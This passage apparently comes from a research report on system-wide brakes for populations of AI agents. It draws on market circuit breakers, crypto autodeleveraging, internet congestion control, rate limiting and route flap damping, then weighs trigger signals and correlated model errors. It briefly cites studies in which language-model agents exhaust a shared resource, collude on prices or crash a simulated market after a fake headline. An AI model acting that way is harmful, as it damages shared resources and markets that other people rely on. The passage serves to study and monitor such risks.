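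InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* attributes 220 of the pauses to ordinary stocks and other securities, and the other 1,058 to just 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Professional traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. This becomes risky when parts of the basket have no current price. That morning nearly half of the shares in question had not started trading on the New York Stock Exchange, where safeguards against extreme moves had delayed the opening. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports remarks by the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, that some funds traded far below the value of what they held.

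So brakes on individual securities can interfere with each other when their prices depend on one another. This can't fully explain what happened on 24 August, though. A large fund of Nasdaq companies also swung wildly, even though every Nasdaq stock opened on time. In addition, 80% of exchange-traded products had no pause that day.

One pause can lead to another when few participants join the auction that reopens trading, because such an auction can easily produce a price that sets off the next pause. SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting* reports that Eric Noll, who ran the brokerage firm Convergex, told an SEC advisory committee that market makers (firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell) had often stayed out of these auctions, and that their absence prolonged the cycle. Some exchanges now extend a reopening auction if the price would land outside a set range. After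 the halts of March 2020, the MWCB Working Group found that funds on exchanges with this rule were less likely to pause again within half an hour than funds on Nasdaq, which had not yet adopted it. The funds also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Four days in China

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016 and withdrew it after four trading days. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%.

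On the first day, the index fell 5% shortly after 1 p.m. Trading stopped for 15 minutes, and about six minutes after it resumed, the index was down 7%. On 7 January, the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening. It was down 7% about two minutes after the halt ended, and trading ended for the day before 10 a.m. The Chinese securities regulator suspended the breaker that evening and said it had done more harm than good.

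Many people took this as proof that a halt can cause the selling it is meant to stop. The speed of the second fall on both days suggests that investors were hurrying to sell before the market closed. They also had other reasons to sell that week. Economic data were weak, the currency was falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The CSI 300 lost about a fifth of its value over the month, most of it with no breaker in place, so the breaker did not cause the slump, though it may have made those two days worse.

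### The rush towards a known threshold

Economists call this rush the magnet effect, and had a theory of it two decades before the Chinese breaker. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, considers traders who need to trade within a limited time. Large orders move the price against the trader who places them, so traders normally spread them out. For example, a fund might have to sell $200 million of shares today to repay its investors, and plan to sell half now and half in an hour. But if the index is down 6.5% and trading halts at 7%, a halt before the second sale would prevent the fund from raising the money in time, so it sells everything now at a worse price. If enough funds do the same, they push the index down to 7% and trigger the halt.

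The model also covers two markets where only the main one halts trading. As the price nears the threshold for a halt, traders move to the secondary market. Much the same happened in 2010, when New York Stock Exchange customers' orders for Accenture shares went to other markets.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) reaches a similar result without forced sellers. Its model has two groups of investors who disagree about how well a stock will do. The optimists borrow money to hold more of it, which is safe only if they can sell quickly when the price drops. During a halt they can't sell, and bad enough news could cost them more than they own. They therefore sell shares to repay their loans before the price reaches the threshold, and the pessimists have to buy those shares. The pessimists pay only what the stock is worth to them, so the price near the threshold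 is lower and more volatile than it would be with no breaker, which makes a halt more likely.

In this second model, the market stays closed for the rest of the day once it stops. Being unable to trade for hours is much more dangerous for someone with borrowed money than being unable to trade for 15 minutes. The theory should therefore apply most strongly to closures like those at China's 7% and America's 20% thresholds, and less to short halts. Both models require only that traders know the threshold and lose something by waiting, which could be as true of AI agents as of people.

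*Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991) makes the best case for a trading halt. When a flood of sell orders arrives, a buyer who finds the price attractive doesn't know at what price an order will execute. Many such buyers stay away, which is why the price falls so far. A halt followed by an auction lets them see how much others want to sell and name the highest price they will pay. By this reasoning, the price recovers because the halt brings buyers back.

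The two effects can occur together, one before the halt and the other after it, which makes them hard to measure. A price that has fallen 6% in an hour may well fall another 1% for the same reason. Researchers therefore have to show that prices speed up near a threshold by more than their earlier movement would predict. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay, 2003) tested for this in Taiwan, where no stock could then move more than 7% in a day. Prices did accelerate as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak, which gives little support to using the theory to explain crashes.

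The distance between thresholds may matter more than the level of the first one. In New York in 1997 and in China in 2016, the threshold for closing the market for the day was less than 3 percentage points below the threshold for the first halt, and both markets soon reached it. After 1997, the industry came to believe that the small gap had added to the selling. But a nearby threshold is easier to reach even if it causes no extra selling.

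### March 2020

The current US thresholds are further apart, and they went untested until the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The 7% halt then stopped the market four times in eight trading days. The MWCB Working Group's review gives these figures, with each fall measured from the previous day's close:

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
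| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The halt mechanism worked, with some problems. The futures exchange did not receive the stock exchanges' halt messages automatically, so its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading manually about a minute late, by which time about 4,400 contracts had traded. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts began. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, before most of the companies in the index had traded.

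The review concludes that the halts calmed the market and did no harm. Its main evidence is that second-to-second changes in quoted prices, which were unusually large on the four mornings, soon shrank after each reopening to about the level of other days in that turbulent spring. All the stocks in the S&P 500 were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. A separate study reached the same conclusion, according to *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges. Investment Executive reports that this study also found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened after the halts, which made trading more expensive.

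Exchanges and trading firms wrote the first of these studies, and the exchanges' trade association published the second. A more basic problem is that every US stock stopped at the same moment, so nobody can compare the halted market with one that stayed open. Markets often calm down after a violent opening even without a halt. The figures show that the halts caused no collapse in trading, but they are much weaker evidence that the halts calmed the market.

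The review also argues against a magnet effect. On all four days the index fell further after trading resumed, which the reviewers take to mean that the 7% threshold had not determined where prices settled. But a 7% halt can happen only once a day, so after trading resumed there was no longer a 7% threshold to attract traders. The theory concerns the minutes before a halt, and on three of the four days trading had been open for less than six minutes when it was halted. 18 March was the only day the index approached the threshold slowly, over about two hours.

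The review has more useful evidence from two days when the index approached a threshold without reaching it. On 11 March it fell 6.07% before turning back, and on 16 March it stopped falling within a percentage point of the 13% threshold. Each is a single case, but together they count against a strong magnet effect at both levels. No US market has come close enough to the 20% threshold, which closes the market for the day, to test for the effect there.

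False trips should be rare at these settings. According to the review, the S&P 500 had fallen 7% or more below the previous close on only 16 days since 1962, including the four in March 2020.

### Cutting positions by rank

A halt applies equally to all traders. Cryptocurrency exchanges use a different brake, automatic deleveraging, which lets trading continue but forcibly closes positions held by winning traders.

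Perpetual futures are contracts that let people bet on the price of a currency such as Bitcoin with no expiry date. Traders put up only a fraction of the value as collateral. Someone with $1,000 can hold a $10,000 position, and a 10% fall in the price then wipes out the collateral. The exchange tries to close the position a little earlier, say at 9%. If the price suddenly drops 12%, the trader loses $1,200 but has only $1,000 to pay it. Normally an insurance fund covers the missing $200. In a crash, thousands of accounts can fail like this and empty the fund. The exchange then owes its winning traders more than it has, so it closes some of their positions to make up the shortfall.

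The trigger signal is therefore the exchange's own unpaid losses, and the exchange chooses which positions to close by ranking them. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) traces the usual formula to BitMEX, which in 2016 began to rank positions by profit multiplied by leverage (the size of a position relative to its collateral). A trader with a 50% profit at 10 times leverage scores 5, and one with an 80% profit at 2 times leverage scores 1.6, so the exchange closes the first trader's position before the second's. Exchanges that use this formula handle well over 95% of trading in perpetual futures.

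The largest test came on 10 October 2025, when a crash in cryptocurrency prices emptied insurance funds. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) recounts that several exchanges, including Binance and Hyperliquid, cut positions at once. Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Chitra, who works for the crypto risk company Gauntlet, compared these closures with the smallest cut that would have covered the shortfall. He estimates that Hyperliquid took $45.0 million to $51.7 million too much from profitable traders and closed about $650 million of positions unnecessarily.

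The value of open contracts on Hyperliquid fell by nearly half afterwards and had not recovered by the end of November. Some traders blamed the cuts, but Binance's business recovered even though Chitra's comparison suggests that Binance overused deleveraging far more than Hyperliquid did.

Some smaller exchanges cut every winning position by the same percentage instead, and Chitra proves that this is the fairest rule under his definition of fairness. He also proves that no rule can fully protect the exchange's solvency, its future income and its traders' profits at once. Under any version, traders can take bigger risks when they expect the winners to cover part of their losses.

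The ranking also doesn't account for why a trader holds a position. Some traders who own Bitcoin bet on a fall in its price only to limit their losses if it does fall. In a crash, that bet shows a large profit and moves up the ranking. If the exchange closes it, the trader still owns the Bitcoin but loses the protection while the price is falling.

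## How networks and online services limit traffic

On the internet, senders mostly limit their own traffic. No single operator controls the millions of computers that share the internet's links in the way that a power company can cut off a street. The network instead relies on each computer to slow down when a link is overloaded, using a method prompted by a breakdown in 1986.

### The congestion collapse of 1986

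Computers divide data into packets, which routers pass from one link to the next. If packets arrive faster than the next link can carry them, the router queues them, and once the queue is full it drops new arrivals. The receiver acknowledges the packets it gets, and the sender resends any packet that isn't acknowledged within a set time.

*Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reports that in October 1986 the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, which are 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Packets waited in queues for longer than the senders' time limits, so the senders resent packets that were still on their way, and the copies made the queues longer. In one of Jacobson's recordings of a connection starting up, only 35% of the available capacity carried useful data, and some of the data was sent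 five times.

Jacobson's remedy was to change the senders' software. Each sender keeps a window, the number of packets it may have in transit before it must wait for an acknowledgement. It adds one packet to the window after every round trip without a loss, and halves the window when a packet goes missing. Engineers call this additive increase and multiplicative decrease. A sender whose packets keep failing also waits longer before each new attempt, which is called exponential backoff.

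Suppose senders A and B share a link that overflows when they have 48 packets in transit between them, and both lose a packet each time it does:

| Round trip | A's window | B's window | Total | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 8 | 48 | Overflow, so both halve |
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 24 | Both add one packet per round trip |
| 13 | 32 | 16 | 48 | Overflow, so both halve |
| 14 | 16 | 8 | 24 | Both add one packet per round trip |
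| 26 | 28 | 20 | 48 | Overflow, so both halve |
| 27 | 14 | 10 | 24 | Both add one packet per round trip |
| 39 | 26 | 22 | 48 | Overflow, so both halve |

Adding one packet to each window leaves the gap between A and B unchanged, and halving both windows halves it. The gap therefore shrinks from 32 packets to 4, although neither sender has any information about the other. Jacobson warns that raising the window by a percentage instead would make the traffic swing wildly, because a network fills easily and drains slowly.

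He tested the method with four simultaneous transfers over one slow link. With the old software, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were repeats, and one transfer ran at a sixteenth of the speed of the fastest. With the new software, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the slowest transfer ran at more than half the speed of the fastest. ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network, says in *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet* that the solution is still in use.

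A lost packet triggers this brake, and nobody has to find out whose traffic filled the queue. But the brake slows only senders that obey it. If sender A keeps 40 packets in transit regardless of losses, sender B's window moves between 4 and 8 packets for as long as A continues. Jacobson recognised that the senders' software could not guarantee fair shares, and thought only the routers had enough information to do so.

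### Dropping packets before the queue is full

When senders learn of congestion only from a full queue, the warning comes late and tends to reach many of them at once, so they all slow down and then speed up together. Jacobson wanted routers to signal earlier, when a small reduction by each sender would still be enough.

Random early detection warns senders to slow down by dropping a few packets at random. The router tracks the average length of its queue, so a short burst makes little difference. Suppose it drops nothing while the average is below 20 packets. Above 20, the chance of dropping each arriving packet rises steadily to 10% at an average of 60, and beyond that the router drops every arriving packet. At an average of 40, each packet has a 5% chance of being dropped. A sender with 100 packets passing through will lose about five, while a sender with two will probably lose none. Heavy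 senders therefore get most of the warnings, even though the router keeps no record of who sent what. The warnings also reach different senders at different times.

This still relies on senders backing off, because a sender that ignores the losses gets 95% of its packets through. Later methods use an earlier signal. In TCP Vegas, published in 1994, senders respond to growing delay before any packet is lost, as Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* recounts.

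### Rate limits and priorities

Online services cannot rely on customers to limit their own requests, so they also refuse some requests. According to *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (2025), a provider has to decide how much of the service each request uses, whose requests to count together and over what period, and what to do with requests that exceed the limit.

The token bucket is a common way to enforce such a limit. It allows short bursts but caps the long-run average rate. Suppose a client's bucket holds up to 50 tokens and gains 10 per second. Each request uses one token, and the service refuses requests when the bucket is empty. A client that has been idle can send 50 requests at once and then 10 per second, or 650 in the first minute.

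A separate bucket for each client is an agent-level limit, and it gives little protection against correlated behaviour. A thousand clients with full buckets can send 50,000 requests in the same second without any of them exceeding its limit. A single bucket shared by all clients is a population-level brake, but a few clients that send too many requests can empty it for everybody.

Google's *Handling Overload*, a chapter on how the company runs its own services, gives an example of customers' individual limits adding up to more than a service's capacity. A service with 10,000 processors might let Gmail and Calendar use up to 4,000 each, Android 3,000 and Google+ 2,000, a total of 13,000 before counting other customers. This is efficient as long as the customers' peaks come at different times. Google also warns against measuring load by counting requests, because one request can take far more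 work than another, and recommends measuring the processor time requests use instead.

An overloaded service can refuse the least important requests first. Google assigns each request one of four priority levels. The top level is for requests whose failure would seriously affect users, and the next is the default for live services. The lower two are for work that can wait or fail, such as batch jobs that can retry hours later. As its load rises, a server starts refusing low-priority requests before high-priority ones. It measures load by how many tasks are running or waiting for a processor, and smooths that number so that a brief spike doesn't cause refusals.

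The label also passes automatically to any further requests that the first one causes, so requests reaching a server deep inside the system still indicate whether a user is waiting. This solves part of the problem with exempting urgent cases, mostly because Google runs both the services that send requests and those that receive them. It can standardise the labels and set a separate quota for each level, so a team that marked everything as critical would soon use up its critical quota. Separate companies would need some similar way to discourage overuse of the urgent label.

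The choice of which requests to drop also depends on whether they will be retried. Goh (2018), in a talk for engineers, advises dropping background work first but sparing requests that are known to trigger many retries when refused.

### Throttling at the client

Refusing a request takes work too. If the request is only a quick lookup in memory, refusing it may cost nearly as much as answering it, and a server can become overloaded just by saying no. Google's solution is for the client's own software to hold back requests that the server would probably refuse. The software counts how many requests the application has tried to make in the past two minutes and how many the server has accepted. It then refuses each new request with this probability:

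refusal probability = max(0, (requests − K × accepts) / (requests + 1))

K is usually 2. If an application has made 1,000 requests and the server has accepted 300, the probability that the client holds back a new request is (1,000 − 2 × 300) ÷ 1,001, or about 40%. About 600 of every 1,000 requests then reach the server, which accepts 300 and refuses 300. With K = 1.1, the client would hold back about 67%, and the server would refuse only about 30. Google generally prefers K = 2, although it wastes more requests, because the extra requests let clients discover sooner that the server has recovered.

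The 1 in the denominator keeps the probability of rejection below 100%. Apache Beam's *Source code for apache_beam.io.components.adaptive_throttler*, an open-source version, explains that without it clients could throttle themselves to zero. After 1,000 requests with no accepts, about one new request in a thousand still goes through. The throttle therefore lifts gradually, without a separate decision to lift it. The method works badly for clients that send requests only occasionally, because they have too little recent history to base the probability on.

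A software circuit breaker stops a client from calling a service that keeps failing. It might block all calls for 30 seconds once half of the last 20 have failed, then let one trial call through. Calls resume if the trial succeeds; otherwise the wait starts again. Each client decides from its own failures, but clients that lose the service at the same moment will also test it and return to it at the same moment. Adding a random amount of time to each client's wait spreads out the trial calls and the returning traffic.

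### Overload that outlasts its cause

Many clients retry when a service refuses a request or takes too long to respond. These retries can keep the service overloaded after the original problem has gone. Engineers call a flood of retries a retry storm, and overload that sustains itself a metastable failure. Bronson and colleagues introduced the second term in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). They consider the feedback loop, rather than the trigger, to be the root cause because many different triggers can start the same loop (quoted in Brooker, 2021).

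*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests per second and normally receives 5. Clients that get no answer within five seconds try again, up to five times. Demand rises to 15 requests per second for ten minutes, then returns to 5. The server stays overloaded even after demand returns to normal if its queue can hold 150 requests, but recovers if the queue can hold only 35.

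A server can answer more requests in time by refusing some of them sooner. A request at the back of a queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, and by then the client has given up and sent more copies, so the server works at full speed on requests that nobody is waiting for. If the queue is capped at 35, the longest wait is 3.5 seconds and every answer arrives in time.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) derives a safe load by dividing normal capacity by the largest possible amplification. If clients retry at most twice, one request can become three, so a service that can handle 3,000 requests per second will always recover if its normal load is below 1,000. With unlimited retries, no load is safe. Most companies don't want to leave two thirds of their capacity idle, so they run above the safe load and accept the risk.

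This affects how much traffic a brake has to cut. Suppose the same service, which normally handles 2,500 requests per second, falls into a retry storm. Cutting new requests to 2,400 would not help, because retries would still fill the remaining capacity. The operators may have to cut new requests below 1,000 for a while. Huang and colleagues found that operators who do not understand the loop have trouble judging how much load to remove, which makes outages longer.

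One study covers 21 metastable failures found by searching hundreds of public incident reports, plus a detailed case from Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the publicly reported failures, and operators shed load in more than half. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade were metastable failures. The reports often lacked detail, so classifying the failures involved judgement, and the study omits failures that companies never wrote up.

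Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that shedding load treats the symptom. In their model, a server handles 35 requests per step, clients make 30 new ones, and a client repeats an unanswered request every four steps without limit. A long enough surge makes the backlog grow forever. The failure disappears if clients use exponential backoff. It also disappears if the server answers first requests before repeats, which avoids the extra waiting that backoff causes. Both fixes are made in advance, though, so an operator already facing a flood of requests may only be able to throttle traffic.

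Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace these failures to components that disturb one another as each restores its own stability. They describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling. The brakes in this section mostly detect overload, so they might not detect swings like that.

Google limits in advance how often programs can retry failed requests. A client makes at most three attempts per request, which could still nearly triple the traffic to a failing service, so each client also keeps retries below 10% of its requests. This cuts the worst case to about 1.1 times the normal traffic. Only the program that directly called the failing one may retry, because if three layers of programs each made three attempts, one user's request could become 27 requests to the service below them.

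### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in one AWS database service led to more than 14 hours of disruption in the company's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, two automated programs updated the same address record in an order that left it empty, so other systems could no longer find the database. Engineers restored the record by 2:25 a.m., and the database was working normally 15 minutes later.

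But customers still couldn't start new virtual servers. The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a temporary lease on each one and renews it every few minutes using the database. During the outage, many of the leases ran out. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before it could finish them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse, the term engineers had used for the internet in the 1980s.

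Engineers had no recovery procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, they throttled incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m. A second system then took until 10:36 a.m. to clear a backlog of network settings for the new servers. Engineers began to relax the throttles at 11:23 a.m., and server launches were back to normal at 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the original fault was repaired.

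An automatic safety mechanism made part of the outage worse. AWS's load balancers spread traffic across many machines and remove any that fail a health check. Some new servers failed the check only because their network settings hadn't arrived yet, so the load balancers kept removing healthy capacity and then restoring it. Engineers turned off part of this mechanism at 9:36 a.m. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

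During an outage, engineers at AWS's Lambda service, which runs short programs on demand, throttled background jobs to keep capacity for requests that someone was waiting for. AWS now plans to have the system that distributes network settings limit incoming work based on the length of its queue.

### Slowing computer worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Antivirus software usually recognises a worm by its code, so somebody has to have studied the worm first. Williamson, in *Throttling Viruses*, proposed limiting how fast a computer can contact machines it hasn't contacted recently. This would slow a worm, which tries as many new machines as it can, more than it would slow ordinary traffic, which mostly goes to the same few machines.

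In *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, Twycross and Williamson (2003) describe a throttle they built at Hewlett-Packard. It lets a computer connect freely to the last five machines it contacted, but to only one new machine per second. Further attempts wait in a queue, so a legitimate connection held by mistake is usually delayed by only a second or two. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all new connections. It stopped Nimda, a real worm, in a quarter of a second, and researchers who used it on their own computers reported no slowdown. Hewlett-Packard later planned to offer it for its servers, according to eWeek.

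The throttle is an agent-level limit, and its effect on the population depended on how many computers had it. On a test network of 16 machines without throttles, the Nimda worm infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half barely changed that. With throttles on three quarters, the worm reached about half the machines in the same time, and with throttles on all of them it did not spread at all. A throttle stops a computer from infecting others but does not protect the computer itself, so each owner has little reason to install one unless everybody does. A worm could also avoid the throttle by contacting fewer than one new machine per second.

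### Route flap damping

Networks on the internet announce to each other which blocks of addresses they can reach. If a faulty line keeps failing and recovering, its route disappears and reappears, and every change triggers messages to routers around the world. Engineers call this flapping. Route flap damping, which became a proposed internet standard in 1998 according to The ISP Column (2007), makes a router ignore a route that changes too often.

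The router keeps a penalty score for each route. On Cisco's default settings, a withdrawal adds 1,000 points, a change in the route's details adds 500, and the score halves every 15 minutes. The router stops using the route when the score passes 2,000 and uses it again when the score falls to 750, or after an hour at most.

These settings suppressed routes that were hardly unstable. When a route disappears from a well-connected part of the internet, routers try one alternative path after another before they stop searching, and each attempt looks like another change. A single fault that causes four such changes and a withdrawal adds 3,000 points, enough to suppress the route for half an hour. Bush, Griffin and Mao (2002), in *Route flap damping*, showed operators that a route could remain suppressed for about an hour after one brief interruption. Mao, Govindan and colleagues, in *Route Flap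 Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence*, found that damping could greatly delay the recovery of fairly stable routes. Pei, Massey and Zhang (2005) concluded from simulations that damping worked as intended only when a route flapped persistently.

Many operators turned damping off. Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, rescued it by raising the threshold. Their measurements from one week in 2010 show what each setting would have done:

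| Threshold | Address blocks suppressed | Update messages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.2% | 53% |
| 6,000 | 1.3% | 81% |
| 12,000 | 0.2% | 89% |

Only 3% of address blocks caused 36% of the messages, so a much higher threshold could still catch the worst blocks. Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 spared nine in ten of the blocks that had been suppressed and still removed about a fifth of the messages. Pelsser and colleagues recommend at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators. They also suggest a test mode in which a router calculates what it would suppress without suppressing anything. A higher threshold makes deliberate abuse only slightly harder, since an attacker can still fake enough flaps to have a victim's addresses cut off.

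Pelsser and colleagues advised manufacturers to keep the old default values to avoid disrupting existing networks. An operator who turned damping on without changing the threshold therefore still got the harmful setting. Six years later, *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping* (Gray, Mosig and colleagues, 2020) reported damping in at least 9% of the networks measured, most of which were using the old defaults.

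## What could serve as the trigger signal for agents

A brake on AI agents needs a signal that distinguishes dangerous activity from normal activity. Route flap damping used a count of route changes, which often failed to make this distinction. Agents also have no obvious equivalent of grid frequency, so someone has to decide what to count and then collect the counts.

### Seven candidates

A useful signal must change fast enough for a brake to act in time, cover most of the agents involved, rise when harm is close but stay low otherwise, and be hard for participants to distort. The entries below are rough judgements because there is little agent traffic to test them on.

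| Signal | Speed | Coverage | Link to harm | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions between agents | Seconds | One platform or payment network | Weak, since a holiday sale raises it too | Easy if transactions are free |
| Switching between marketplaces | Minutes | Needs data from several marketplaces | Strong where sellers have limited supply | Fake accounts can inflate it |
| Depletion of a shared resource | Immediate | Everyone who draws on the resource | Strong | Hard to fake, but one heavy user can cause it |
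| Concentration of resources | Hours or days | Needs to know who owns which agents | Uncertain | Owners can split holdings between identities |
| New tools appearing | Days | Public directories only | Weak | Easy |
| Errors and retries | Seconds | Every caller of one service | Strong for overload, weak otherwise | Easy, by sending bad requests |
| Total exposure to loss | Immediate, if recorded before each action | Usually one organisation's agents | Strong for financial loss | Depends on honest valuation |

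Depletion of a shared pool is the signal closest to grid frequency, because the pool's level reflects every agent's use. The pool's owner can read the level without asking any agent and can calculate when the pool will run out. If 600,000 credits remain at noon and agents are using 100,000 an hour, the pool will be empty at 6 p.m., six hours before a midnight reset. A brake could act on that forecast at noon. Reid and colleagues cite simulations called GovSim that show the danger is realistic. In these, groups of language models managed a shared fishery or pasture, and with neutral instructions they usually exhausted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available.

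*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on markets made up of agents, proposes three of the other signals: a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents monopolising a resource, and the rate at which new tools appear. The rate of new tools has no stable normal level at present. Reid and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute finding that the share of servers offering tools to agents that show signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, mostly through ordinary use of coding agents. To measure whether one group is monopolising a resource, an operator must know which agents belong together, but a population-level brake is supposed to work without that knowledge.

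Error rates help detect overload, but many harmful surges produce no errors. In the energy market, every switching request could succeed while the retailers ran out of power to sell. A trigger based on exposure to loss would detect some of these surges. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) gives the example of fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company that can tolerate $250,000 of exposure a day. Six $50,000 orders would exceed the company's limit, even though each order is within the limit set for the agent.

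Some harms don't involve a surge. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests screening prices and bids for suspiciously stable patterns, since sellers' agents that collude may keep prices high. A brake triggered only by sudden changes would miss this kind of collusion.

Even a signal with a long record can miss a sudden event. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) simulated a stock market in which agents read a fake headline and sold everything. The market crashed in every run with 400 agents, yet the price bands that US exchanges apply to large stocks triggered no trading pause in any of 300 runs with the headline.

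### How much agents act alike

Correlation makes a crowd of agents dangerous, and it also makes the signal itself fluctuate more on ordinary days. Suppose each of N agents varies by the same amount, with variance σ², and any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N. For independent agents it would be σ² divided by their number. The crowd therefore varies as much as a smaller number of independent agents:

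effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about 10. Adding more agents hardly changes the result, because it can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 10 here.

Correlation between agents strongly affects where to put the threshold. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of switching supplier in any hour. The average is 10 switches an hour whether or not the agents are correlated. If they are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, and 40 switches in an hour would almost never happen by chance. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32, so 40 switches would not be unusual. An operator who assumed independence and set the threshold at 40 would repeatedly stop the market for no reason.

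Measured correlations between language models' errors are mostly well above 0.1. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ten copies of a small Llama model bet on which of two answers was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and using forty copies brought no improvement. Across four model families, the correlation averaged 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced it from 0.60 to 0.44. The questions were built around common misconceptions, which may have inflated these correlations.

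Larger models also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software were equivalent to about 1.6 independent models.

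The correlation also depends on what the models are asked. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less affected by extreme questions. But once the researchers subtracted a model's average error on a question, repeated answers from that model were almost uncorrelated. The answers shared a tendency to go wrong on particular questions. A population of agents might therefore look diverse for months and then all act the same way when something misleading happens.

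These studies measured answers, whereas a brake has to deal with actions. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to trade in 64 invented situations. They removed the part of each trade that responded to a gap between the price and the true value, and found that the rest was correlated across models, more strongly among the more capable ones. However many models were averaged, the variance could fall by only about half, from 0.021 to 0.010.

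But acting alike was not always harmful. In simulated markets with accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as language-model traders replaced random ones. When every trader read the same eight misleading comments, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms monitor the effective number of independent agents. That would help set a threshold, but a brake triggered by correlation alone would also stop agents that were all correctly responding to the same news.

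Agents can also synchronise because of what they are told about one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job and a choice of two servers. Server A could handle six jobs a round and server B two. In one test, the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents chose A, the ten that A refused moved to B, and the eight that B refused went back to A. With the counts hidden, most of the refused agents tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

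The way information is presented can also affect whether agents synchronize. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari's *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), agents chose how to move around a circle after reading where the others were. GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries but not when they read histograms, and under one of the conditions Claude agents did the opposite. A correlation measured with one page layout may therefore no longer hold after a platform redesigns its pages.

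### Detecting a change with cumulative sums

The simplest trigger compares each new reading with a threshold. This catches a sudden surge but can miss a smaller increase that lasts for hours. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a statistical method that adds up small excesses until they amount to strong evidence of a change.

Suppose a comparison site normally receives 100 switching requests a minute. The operator allows a slack of 10 for ordinary variation and sets the threshold for the running sum at 100. Each minute, the site subtracts 110 from the number of requests and adds the result to the sum. If the sum falls below zero, it resets to zero, so low traffic overnight can't offset a surge in the morning.

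| Minute | Requests | Requests − 110 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 97 | −13 | 0 |
| 3 | 118 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 125 | 15 | 23 |
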